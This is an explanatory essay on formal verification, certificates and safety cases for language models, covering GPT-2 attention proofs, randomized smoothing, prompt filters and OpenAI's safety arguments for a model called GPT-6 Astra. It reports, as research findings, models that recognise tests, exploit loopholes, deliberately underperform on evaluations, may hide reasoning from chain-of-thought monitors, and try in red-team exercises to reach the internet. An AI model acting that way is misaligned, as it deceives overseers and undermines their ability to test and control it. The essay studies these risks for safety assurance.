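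Three catches out of three is still a small sample. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a search that finds only 37% of such flaws would catch three in a row 5% of the time. At that detection rate, a clean audit would multiply the odds of safety by at most 1.6. Thirty catches out of thirty would raise the lower limit on the detection rate to about 90%, and a clean audit would then multiply the odds by about 10, if false alarms stayed rare. These figures would apply to real flaws only if the planted ones were as hard to find, and Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide.

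## Certificates for language models: what has been proved so far

A certificate would cover the inputs that red teams miss, including any that a model doesn't recognize as a test. Nobody has produced one for a whole chatbot. Researchers have certified small text classifiers, parts of GPT-2 (a language model that OpenAI released in 2019) and a few properties of the answers that larger models give to a single prompt. Some of these guarantees hold only with a stated probability.

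### What changes from images to text

Formal verification of neural networks began in computer vision and moved to language later, as Casadio recounts. Pixel brightness varies continuously, so a small box around an image contains many other images. There is no text between "cat" and "dog", but a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and a verifier can put a box around those numbers. The smallest version of GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token.

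Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU. An attention head gives each position j that it can look at a score a_j, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the softmax formula

s_j = e^(a_j) / (e^(a₁) + e^(a₂) + …).

Each attention score is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input, whereas a ReLU network multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights. Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on such products. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, x² is never negative, but multiplying the interval by itself gives a range from −1 to 1. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) attempts to tighten the bounds on the softmax step and tests its method on small attention models that classify pictures of digits and clothes.

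Transformers also contain *layer normalization*, which subtracts the mean from a list of values and divides by their standard deviation. If the bounds allow a standard deviation close to 0, the bounds on the result can be enormous. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) left out the division, which gave much tighter bounds with similar accuracy. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, kept it. Plain intervals gave them bounds about 10¹⁵ wide, so they instead used the fact that d normalized values have a mean of 0 and squares that add up to at most d. This means that no value can exceed √(d − 1), which is about 27.7 for GPT-2 before the layer's final scaling.

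Verifying large models also takes a lot of memory, because the usual tools keep all the weights and linear bounds on one graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes two ways to divide the work between two processors. The first splits both the weights and the bounds. On a network with one hidden layer and about a billion weights, it cut peak memory per processor from 27 gigabytes to 13.5. But it falls back on intervals inside the split parts, and on a six-layer network this shifted the bounds by about 750, far too much to prove anything useful. The second method splits only the stored weights and reassembles each layer when needed. It gave exactly the same bounds as one processor and cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

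Neither method has yet been run on a language model, only on fully connected and convolutional networks. The billion-weight example suggests that the number of weights is not the main obstacle, since a single hidden layer is easy to bound at any width.

Finally, a chatbot generates many tokens, and each one becomes part of the input for the next, so a certificate for the first token doesn't cover the second.

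### Which prompts a certificate covers

Most certificates for language models cover a small box around the embeddings of one text. Zhang and colleagues mainly used boxes that let each number change by up to 0.001 or 0.002. They calculated that this is 3% to 7% of the change needed to reach the nearest other token. The original text is therefore the only real text in the box. Such a certificate shows that the model's behavior doesn't depend on tiny numerical details, but it no longer applies if a user changes even one word.

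Replacing words with synonyms is closer to what users do. If each of ten words in a sentence has five acceptable versions, there are nearly ten million possible sentences. A verifier can cover them all at once by enclosing each word's five embeddings in a convex region. Each region also contains many points that are not words, which can cause "unknown" verdicts. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses sets of embeddings in a similar way to certify fairness, meaning that a model's output stays consistent across gender-related terms.

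Replacing boxes with lists of words can even make the exact answer easier to compute. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) proves that certifying a single attention head is NP-hard when embeddings vary within boxes, but that the exact worst case is efficient to compute for listed token substitutions. A simplified example shows why this is plausible. Suppose the position that is looking stays fixed, and each of ten other positions can hold any of 20 tokens. Each token has a score a and a value w, and the head outputs the average of the values, weighted by eᵃ. The output can exceed a level λ only if the sum of

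eᵃ(w − λ)

over the ten positions can be above 0. Each position adds its own term, so a verifier can pick the worst token for each position separately. It needs 200 calculations for each λ it tries, instead of checking 20¹⁰ combinations, or about ten trillion. This shortcut works for one head, but a full model feeds the outputs of many heads into further layers.

A certificate can also cover a fixed list of prompts, or a share of the prompts drawn from a stated distribution. None of these sets comes close to including all possible prompts. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ different inputs.

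### Certified attention in GPT-2

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what each part of a model does, usually by watching the model process particular texts. They might find that a certain head attends mostly to an earlier copy of the current word. Zhang and colleagues ask whether such a finding still holds everywhere in a small box around the text.

Their method uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose there are three weights, with bounds of 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.4. A verifier that considered each range separately couldn't prove that the first weight is larger than the second, because both could be 0.5. But the three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the largest.

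For deeper layers, they avoid carrying a set through one layer at a time, because the errors build up too fast. They calculate how each internal value would change if the model responded to small changes in a straight line, and add an allowance for the curvature that this ignores. The table shows how often they certified that a head's most-attended token stays the same, compared with how often an attack failed to change it:

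| Model and layer | Allowed change | Certified | Attack failed | CROWN | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters), second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 51.2% | 0.7 seconds |
| GPT-2 (124 million), first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 43.5% | 5 seconds |
| GPT-2 (124 million), second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 0.2% | 22 seconds |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million), second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 0.8% | 45 minutes |

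The gap between the "certified" and "attack failed" columns contains the verdicts that remain "unknown". It grows from 2.5 percentage points in the first layer of GPT-2 to 30 in the second, and to 50 in the larger model. The calculation also took about 120 times as long for the larger model, which has 355 million parameters rather than 124 million, even though the allowed change was half as large.

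Zhang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same, a test that involves all 12 layers. They certified 49 of 50 texts for changes of up to 0.0005, 46 for up to 0.001 and 20 for up to 0.002. They know of no earlier end-to-end result for a model this large.

The allowance for curvature in these deeper results is an estimate, so the results are not certificates in the strict sense. The researchers measure the error at randomly chosen points and multiply it by a safety factor. When that factor was 1.5, an attack overturned two of the next-token certificates. The researchers found no more violations after raising it to 2, but the factor could still be too small for some other text.

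Zhang and colleagues have a formula that gives a guaranteed allowance for error. On a small four-layer model, their sampled estimate of the error was at most 1.33% of the guaranteed figure, so a sound version of their method would have to allow for at least 75 times as much error. A smaller allowance makes a false certificate more likely, though Zhang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the estimate is well within safe limits.

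One set of first-layer results is more worrying, because it isn't supposed to depend on sampling. The property tested was that the most-attended token keeps at least a fifth of a head's attention. For changes of up to 0.005, the method certified 85.4% of 480 cases, but the attack failed in only 44.8%. Every successful attack is a counterexample, so unless the two tests measured different things, at least 40% of the cases received false certificates. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless present this result as a strength of their method.

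The first-layer results on the most-attended token don't have this problem, and they can add to what interpretability researchers know. Earlier work had found two heads in GPT-2 that both detect repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 prompts, with changes of up to 0.0005, and certified one head on all 60 and the other on only one. They describe this as a large difference in robustness. However, a missing proof doesn't show that a head is unstable, so the second head may have been stable on some prompts where the verdict was "unknown".

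These results are far from covering a frontier model. Openly released models have reached a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the smallest GPT-2, and the makers of the strongest models don't publish parameter counts. The GPT-2 attention tests used inputs of eight tokens, while current chatbots accept hundreds of thousands.

### Checking the tools that explain a model

Many interpretability findings describe a stand-in for part of the model. For example, a *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites a layer's values as a short list of active features. People or other models then label each feature, for example as "mold growth". A safety auditor who reads these labels needs the stand-in to match the real layer, including on unusual inputs.

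In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) first attacked the stand-ins with paraphrases. They compared the 20 most active features before and after paraphrasing, and measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number in either list. For a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer. Rephrasing the whole sentence reduced it to 0.05.

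They then used a verifier called CORA to bound the mismatch between a layer and its stand-in. CORA treats the two as one network that outputs their difference, and tries to prove that no number in the difference exceeds some limit δ. A search finds the smallest δ it can prove, while an attack finds the largest mismatch it can produce. The true maximum lies between the two. In one early layer of GPT-2, the proved limit was below 1, about as large as the changes that paraphrases cause in the layer itself. In later layers, both the proved limit and the mismatch the attack found were larger, so the rise in the limit doesn't come only from loose bounds.

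Certified training of a stand-in cut the proved limit by about 90%, but only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in the top 20. The verifier can prove this for a feature if fewer than 20 other features could reach its lowest possible activation. The other 17 or 18 are "unknown", but part of the instability is real, since GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next token for 21% of the one-word paraphrases.

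Each of these proofs covers one layer. CORA can't yet propagate a set of sentences through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff run sample paraphrases through it and draw a region around the values that reach the layer. A paraphrase they didn't sample could produce values outside that region. They hope to connect the proofs by showing that each layer maps everything in its region into the next layer's region. In their example from the middle of GPT-2, the regions are still about five times too small for that.

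### Proofs about a simpler version

Another approach is to replace the model with something easier to analyze. Agarwal and colleagues convert a one-layer transformer into a *weighted automaton*, a machine with a finite number of states, where each token triggers weighted transitions between states. Computer scientists have long had methods for proving properties of such machines.

The conversion first replaces attention with a simple recurrent network. Attention computes a weighted average, and the network computes exactly the same average by reading the tokens in order and updating two running totals. The second step builds a table of the network's output for every possible beginning of a text combined with every possible ending, each up to a fixed length, and compresses the table into a small number of states. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a limit of two tokens for each half, the table would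 have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries.

A proof about the automaton applies to the transformer only as far as the two agree. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also give a statistical test of whether samples from a model fit an automaton to within a tolerance ε, with a stated confidence. If ε measures the total difference in probability over all texts, the probability of a particular kind of output can differ by as much as ε/2. For ε = 0.01, a model that gives a harmful output once in 200 tries could fit an automaton that never gives one.

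*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) changes a model the size of GPT-2 so that properties of it can be proved. It replaces the mechanism that handles quotation marks with a short symbolic program and adjusts the model so that nothing bypasses the program. The proofs show that the remaining circuit matches the program on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, and that each of the circuit's three connections is necessary. They don't apply to the original GPT-2.

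In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied how much understanding a model helps in proving facts about its performance. Their small transformers read a few numbers and output the largest. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 16.8 million possible lists. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is very long. One could write a shorter proof by arguing that the model attends to the largest number and copies it, then bounding how much the rest of the model could interfere.

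Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and tried them on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs generally gave lower guaranteed accuracies, though a more faithful understanding of the model improved the guarantee. The gap between guaranteed and real accuracy corresponds to an incomplete verifier's "unknown" answer. The guarantee is also an average, so a proof of 95% accuracy would allow up to 840,000 wrong answers without identifying any of them. Gross and colleagues consider small, patternless errors the main obstacle, because they add up and no short argument can show that they cancel.

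### Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

*Randomized smoothing* avoids analyzing the weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times and take a vote on the labels. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least p, with p above ½, then no change of total size below

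R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome of the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a bell curve has a share p of its area. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the method estimates a lower limit from samples, typically 100,000 per image. If this limit is ½ or less, the method *abstains*. The image may be close to another class, or there may only have been too few samples or too much noise. When the method does issue a certificate, there is a small chance, usually set at 1 in 1,000, that the samples were misleading and the certificate is false. The guarantee covers only the vote, so it doesn't apply if a developer deploys the original classifier without the noise.

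Because smoothing needs only the classifier's answers, it works on larger networks than bound propagation. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes of total size below 0.5. For text, the noise has to delete or replace words at random, and the certificate covers a limited number of word changes. Smoothing is harder for chatbots because a judge has to sort the answers into harmful and harmless before the vote, and generating 100,000 answers for each prompt takes a lot of computation.

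*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a guarantee for chatbots that needs neither noise nor sampling. It places a filter in front of the model. To guard against attackers who add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, the filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions is the original request, so if the filter recognizes that request as harmful, it will block the attack, whatever tokens were added.

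This guarantee covers an astronomical number of prompts, and its proof takes only a few lines. But it applies only to requests the filter already recognizes as harmful, so it doesn't cover a paraphrase that fools the filter. The filter also checks 21 versions of each harmless prompt, and a mistake on any of them sets off a false alarm. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of versions to check grows very quickly. For a prompt of 100 tokens with ten insertions, there are more than 10¹³ ways to remove ten tokens.

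Random test runs also guarantee, with a stated confidence, an upper limit on how often a chatbot fails on prompts from one distribution. If that limit is higher than the developer can accept, the result amounts to "unknown". The limit can also be wrong because of an unlucky sample or a judge's errors.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) consider a single prompt, where the only randomness is in the model's choice of words. They treat the possible answers as a tree in which every branch is a token with a known probability. Once a partial answer is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful branches found so far gives a lower limit on the chance of a harmful answer, with no confidence level needed.

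The search favors branches where the model's internal values resemble those behind known harmful answers. If this guidance is poor, the lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer will be weaker but still valid. In one test, Llama 3.2 3B chose each token from the ten most likely. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave a 95% interval from 0 to 5.2% for the chance of one. With the same number of generated tokens, the tree search proved that this chance was at least 1 in 2.4 million.

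The exact part of the result therefore shows that the model is *unsafe* on this prompt, while the evidence for safety is only statistical. In principle, the tree could also give an exact upper limit on the chance of a harmful answer, equal to 1 minus the combined probability of all the complete answers that the judge has passed. But proving that this chance is below 1 in a million would require finding harmless answers that together make up more than 99.9999% of the probability, whereas one harmful branch is enough to prove a lower limit above 0.

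### No formal definition of harm or alignment

Nazeri and colleagues note that nobody can list all harmful answers, so they use a judge to classify answers. In their main experiments, the judge counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three terms. This specification is precise, but it would flag a refusal that mentioned one of the terms and pass dangerous instructions that avoided them all.

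Using a trained classifier as the judge doesn't solve this. A verifier could in theory treat the chatbot and the judge as one large network and prove that the judge never flags an answer. But this would only prove something about the judge's verdicts, so a chatbot that gives harmful answers would still satisfy the specification if the judge missed all of them.

Alignment, meaning that a model reliably acts as its developers and users intend, is harder to specify because it depends on more than the text. A programming assistant's report that all the tests passed is honest if it ran them and deceptive if it knew it hadn't. A specification would have to refer to what the assistant did and to what its activations represent. The interpretability certificates for GPT-2 might one day help establish what activations represent, but so far they cover only which tokens a head attends to and which features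 stay active.

Precise rules are easier to write for an agent's actions than for its words. A program can check a rule such as "never delete a file outside the project folder." *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys tools that check an agent's plan before it runs, or monitor each step against rules about the order of events, which takes milliseconds per rule. It finds that translation and scale remain open problems. A rule can also permit an action without covering its content, so an agent allowed to email customers can obey every rule about recipients and still send them false information.

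## What published safety arguments rest on

Nobody can yet prove that a whole chatbot is safe, and researchers disagree about whether a developer needs such a proof before releasing a chatbot. Some want to build AI systems so that proofs are possible. Others think a good argument from tests is enough, and OpenAI made arguments of that kind in its 2026 safety documents.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose using three components to prove that an AI is safe. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world and how uncertain those effects are. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification within the world model.

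The digit classifier needs no world model, because its specification concerns only the network's own scores. An AI that helps run an electricity grid does need one, because its output is a command and the danger lies in what happens on the grid afterwards. Let s be the state of the grid, f(s) the AI's command and d a disturbance, such as a jump in demand. The statement to prove is then

∀s, d: P(s, d) ⇒ Q(M(s, f(s), d)),

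where M is the world model, P picks out the states and disturbances of interest, and Q is the condition that every safe result meets.

Suppose a power line can carry 100 megawatts. The AI chooses a flow u, and the actual flow differs from u by at most 5 megawatts, so the line is safe whenever u is at most 95. Adding a small program that replaces any higher command with 95 would be much easier for a developer than proving that the AI never chooses more than 95. The proof would then be about that program, so the size of the AI wouldn't matter.

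This is one answer to the objection that proofs don't scale to large networks. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, put £59 million into a program called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. The plan was to build *gatekeepers* of this general kind for particular uses, such as managing electricity grids. A gatekeeper for a chatbot would be far harder to build, because it would need a model of what people do with the answers and a formal definition of harm, which nobody has.

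Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof holds only for a mathematical model and can't guarantee what happens in the physical world. If a heat wave shifts the flow by 8 megawatts instead of the 5 assumed in the model, the line can overload even if the proof is correct. Dickson thinks the most worrying threats are also the hardest to model, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. For example, a proof that an AI's advice could never help start a pandemic would need a model of how pathogens behave in human bodies and spread between them.

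One reply is that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. If the model allows the flow to vary by 20 megawatts and the program caps u at 80, the proof also covers the heat wave, but the line carries 15 megawatts less. The same tradeoff arises when verifiers use relaxations.

Someone still has to establish that the flow never varies by more than 20 megawatts, and the only way to get evidence for that is to observe real grids. So even a guaranteed safe AI would depend partly on measurement and testing.

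Dickson also doubted that progress in AI would help much in time. AI systems have since become far better at finding proofs, which weakens that doubt about the mathematics, but this ability helps much less with checking whether a world model is accurate.

### Evaluations as lower bounds

Developers assess dangerous abilities by testing for them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* that such tests can set lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds.

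Let c be the highest score a model could reach on a set of hacking tasks with any prompts, tools or extra training. If the scoring is correct, every test result is at or below c. Suppose the model solves 30% of the tasks with a plain prompt and 55% after testers give it better tools. Then c is at least 55%, so the first result was at least 25 percentage points too low as an estimate of c. Neither result shows whether a third setup would reach 90%.

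For a dangerous ability, then, a success in testing is like a counterexample, and a failure is like a clean result.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards before releasing models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In effect, the companies treated an "unknown" result as "unsafe", which is the cautious choice. The argument for release then depends on the safeguards, and it needs separate evidence that they work.

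In the same report, which over 100 experts helped prepare, Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing before release has become harder, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Models more often distinguish tests from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests.

Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about evaluating the risk of some kinds of misuse, provided the evaluators put in enough effort. A developer can hire testers at least as skilled as the likely attackers and give them more time and better access. If those testers fail, most attackers will probably fail too, at least until someone discovers a better method. This reasoning doesn't hold when the danger comes from the model itself, because a model might hold back during the tests.

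### How rare is rare enough?

People who think tests can be enough usually set a lower standard than proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why a system is "safe enough", which it defines as not posing unacceptable risk. Feakins and colleagues similarly ask that a system be "acceptably safe", and neither standard requires that the system never fail.

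Tests can support a claim that failures are rare, so much of the disagreement is about how rare they need to be. One rude reply in 10,000 might be acceptable, but Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that even a 0.1% risk of the worst harms could be far too high. Navaie mentions aviation's one-in-a-billion target only as an analogy, because AI has no comparable failure statistics or well-defined failure modes on which to base one.

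Navaie calls alignment an evidence-of-absence problem, which no finite set of tests can fully settle, but doesn't conclude that developers need a proof. Clinical trials can't cover every patient either, yet the rules for running them have made claims about drugs more reliable. Navaie proposes eight principles, including independent verification of results, that would do something similar for safety research. They are meant to make claims easier to audit, but Navaie says that following them would not certify any system as safe.

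A small pilot study suggests that alignment papers rarely cite outside checks of their central claims. Navaie read ten papers and found a substantial discussion of limitations in nine. Four reported worst-case results or results under attack. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red team for its central claim. These figures are rough because they come from ten papers and one reader, and the 95% interval for the share of papers citing any such check runs from 0 to 28%.

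Navaie also warns that passing a test may be evidence that a model is deceptive. This is true only if deceptive models pass more often than honest ones. If a deceptive model passed 99% of the time and an honest one 95%, a pass would multiply the odds of deception by only 1.04. The more practical problem is that the pass would provide no evidence of honesty.

### What OpenAI's documents rest on

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star." OpenAI says it is hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

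Earlier that month, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents seven main points about the release, and none of them cites a proof. The first is that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The case for releasing it therefore has to rest on how the model behaves and on the safeguards around it, rather than on a claim that it is too weak to do damage.

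| Claim about Astra | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| It resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol | Fixed attack prompts, adaptive attackers, internal and external red teams | How it would respond to attacks that nobody has tried |
| It resists prompt injection better | It withstood 99.79% of automated indirect attacks, up from 96.23% | About 1 attack in 480 still succeeded |
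| It is better aligned | New alignment tests, and about half as many serious flags in a simulation of over 54,000 programming tasks | Whether it behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test |
| It doesn't seem to hide messages in its written reasoning | OpenAI has "not seen evidence" of this | How often the search would have found such messages |

The first three claims are comparisons with an older model, so they could be true of a model that is still unsafe. The comparison on fixed jailbreak prompts may also overstate Astra's improvement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), other models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. A prompt that exploits a weakness in Sol may fail against a model with different weaknesses, even if that model is no safer overall. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, which makes it less likely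 that Astra did well only by learning to resist familiar attacks, but doesn't remove the bias against older models.

OpenAI also ran a harder test, in which the attacker reads each answer and changes its strategy over several turns. The model succeeds at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra again did better than earlier models, against attackers quite different from those in its training. OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests on the model alone. The released product also has classifiers and other safeguards, which should make it harder to break.

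Astra resisted 99.99% of another set of attacks, in which users try to override a developer's instructions. OpenAI describes this result as "saturated", meaning that the test has become too easy to measure further progress. Such an easy test also reveals little about the remaining weaknesses. At the 99.79% rate for indirect attacks, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of getting through at least once.

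The claim about hidden messages is the weakest of the four. Astra writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it answers, and OpenAI monitors that text for signs of misbehavior. A model could evade the monitors by hiding its real reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which is called steganography. OpenAI writes, "We have not seen evidence of steganographic CoT reasoning." It takes this as a sign that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

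That step turns a clean result into an upper bound, but OpenAI's overview gives no detection rate for the search, and OpenAI's other findings are a reason for doubt. Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. In tests where OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught. This also supports Barnett and Thiergart's argument, since a low score is weak evidence of a model's limits if the model can lower its score at will.

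Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the system card to caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also tells readers to weigh the clean results together with the remaining failures, the signs that Astra recognizes tests, and the limits of monitoring, and it clarified which of the alignment tests it had built after training. These cautions are right, but a reader of the short overview would miss most of them.

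OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers the period from training to release. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes its main rules. OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

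OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can prevent or limit the harm. During research, it depends mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think developers can yet count on alignment alone. Once staff or customers use the model, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment and on classifiers that block dangerous requests. After a public release, it also investigates suspicious users.

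Isolation is probably the easiest of these layers to prove things about, because the rules that keep a program off the internet are part of ordinary software and people can state them exactly. But the evidence 日本時事新聞 reports for it is another red-team exercise, in which OpenAI has groups of its strongest models keep trying to reach the internet or break through the barriers.

### "Certified" by a red team

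*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) uses the language of certification for results that come entirely from tests. Chen studies rules for how several AI agents work together, using a three-agent game. Each agent has some resources and decides how much to contribute to a common fund. If the fund is still short of its target after a round, a rule determines who is eliminated, such as the poorest agent or the richest. If it is still short after the third and final round, all remaining agents are eliminated.

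Seven models played 33,924 of these games, and no rule was safest for every model. When the rule removed the richest agent, groups of Gemini 3 Pro agents lost 9% of their members on average, while groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents lost 58%.

Chen therefore proposes certifying rules separately for each deployment:

1. The operator sets a maximum rate at which groups may collapse, and another for how often agents may exploit a vulnerable member.
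2. The operator runs trials with the models and resources of the actual deployment.
3. The operator rejects any rule that exceeds either limit, or that seems likely to become unsafe over time.
4. The remaining rules count as certified for that deployment, along with a list of remaining risks and a plan for monitoring them.

Chen's procedure certifies a rule if its measured failure rates in the trials are low enough. Unlike a system with a verifier's certificate, a certified rule may still fail in exactly the setting where the operator tested it, because the allowed rates can be above zero and the measured rates come from a sample. The procedure also doesn't specify the number of trials. Chen's benchmark used four to six games for each model, rule and combination of resources and target. Six games without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence.

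One of Chen's experiments shows how easily such a result can stop applying. When the rule's text said that the poorest agent would be eliminated, groups of GPT-5.1 agents lost a poorest member in 81% of one-round games. When the text didn't say who would be eliminated, the rate fell to 22% under the same rule. With this second wording, the rate was 65% in three-round games, because agents saw who was eliminated first and worked out the rule. An operator who ran only one-round trials could have certified the second wording for a deployment in which it would usually fail.

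Chen accepts anonymous rules only with continued monitoring, and requires recertification whenever the model, prompt, resources or rule changes. The safety-case template also lists conditions that could defeat the safety argument, including hidden communication between agents and differences between the trials and deployment.

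## Combining certificates, unknowns and attack results in one safety case

A developer who runs a verifier and an attack on the same system usually ends up with some specifications proved, some refuted and some undecided. To use these results in a safety case, the developer must decide how much to rely on the certificates and what to assume about the specifications that weren't proved.

### How often an "unknown" is unsafe

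In an invented example, a developer checks 1,000 specifications, each requiring a classifier to give the right label everywhere near one image. 300 of the specifications are false, and an attack finds violations for 85% of these. A verifier proves 90% of the 700 true specifications.

| Result | Violation exists | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack finds a violation | 255 | 0 | 255 |
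| Verifier proves the specification | 0 | 630 | 630 |
| Unknown | 45 | 70 | 115 |

So 39% of the unknowns are unsafe, compared with 30% of all the specifications. If the attack found 99% of the violations, only 3 of 73 unknowns (4%) would be unsafe. A better verifier raises the unsafe share. If it proved 99% of the true specifications and the attack still found 85% of the violations, 45 of 52 unknowns (87%) would be unsafe.

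In general, if the attack finds a share a of the violations and the verifier proves a share v of the true specifications, an "unknown" multiplies the odds that a specification is violated by

(1 − a) / (1 − v).

An "unknown" is neutral evidence about safety only if the verifier misses the same share of safe cases as the attack misses of unsafe ones. In the first example, counting every unknown as a failure would reject 70 safe cases, and ignoring the unknowns would accept 45 unsafe ones.

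The developer sees only the totals in the last column but can estimate the other entries from the attack's detection rate. If the attack is known to find 85% of violations, then 255 successes imply about 300 violations, of which 45 are still hidden. The estimate is sensitive to errors in that rate. A developer who believed the attack found 95% would infer only 268 violations and conclude that 12% of the unknowns were unsafe, when the true figure is 39%. The rate should therefore be measured on systems whose violations are known and about as hard to find.

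On small networks, an exact solver can check the estimate by settling most of the unknowns, as it did for Salman and colleagues' small digit classifier.

### Splitting the risk by region

The share of specifications that a verifier proves can differ greatly from the share of real use they cover. Suppose the certificates cover 70% of use and the other 30% is unknown. The developer runs 3,000 random tests in the unknown part and sees no failures, which by the rule of three puts the failure rate there below about 0.001. If the certificates are true, the failure rate over all use is at most

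0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003.

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the certificates are all false for one shared reason, such as a bug in the verifier. If nobody has tested the certified part, nothing limits how often it would fail in that case. In the worst case every input there fails, which adds

0.7 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.007.

This is 23 times the unknown part's contribution. The right figure for the doubt may not be 1%, but any doubt above about 1 in 2,300 makes the certified part the larger source of risk. A smaller doubt would be hard to justify, since real verifiers have issued false certificates.

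The remedy is to test and attack the certified part too. If 300 random tests there find no failures, its failure rate is probably below 1% even if the certificates are false, so its contribution to the risk falls from 0.007 to 0.00007. The same result in the unknown part would lower its contribution only from 0.0003 to about 0.00027. In this case, testing reduces the risk far more in the certified part, even though a verifier has already proved it safe.

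These sums add a 95% confidence bound of 0.001 to a degree of belief of 1%. The result is neither a confidence bound nor a probability, but there are two ways to make the calculation consistent.

One way is to turn everything into probabilities. If all failure rates in the unknown part seemed equally likely before the tests, the chance that the next random input there fails is 1 in 3,002. Without tests in the certified part, the total chance of failure is about 0.0071 in the worst case. The other way is to treat the 95% as a degree of belief as well and add the doubts, 5% and 1%. The developer can then be at least 94% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.0003. The second result sounds much better on the same evidence because it leaves out how high the failure rate could be in the remaining 6%, so a safety case should give both results.

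Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use similar formulas for safety cases in general. They take a weighted average of the separate parts of an argument, where each part's weight is its share of the risk. If the unknown 30% of a chatbot's use included nearly all the questions about weapons, that 30% would carry most of the risk and should have most of the weight.

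The parts must also cover every case. In one of their examples, a system faces two hazards, and they add a third part for other cases, such as both hazards at once. Their confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the average is 90.5%. They then multiply this by 99%, their confidence that the division is complete, to get 89.6%.

None of this applies to an attacker, who can choose every input from the unknown part, so neither the certified 70% nor the bound of 0.001 helps. Certificates protect against an attacker only if the system refuses inputs outside the certified part. An image classifier can do this, because a program can check whether an image lies in a certified region, but in this example it would refuse 30% of ordinary inputs.

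### Two arguments for the same claim

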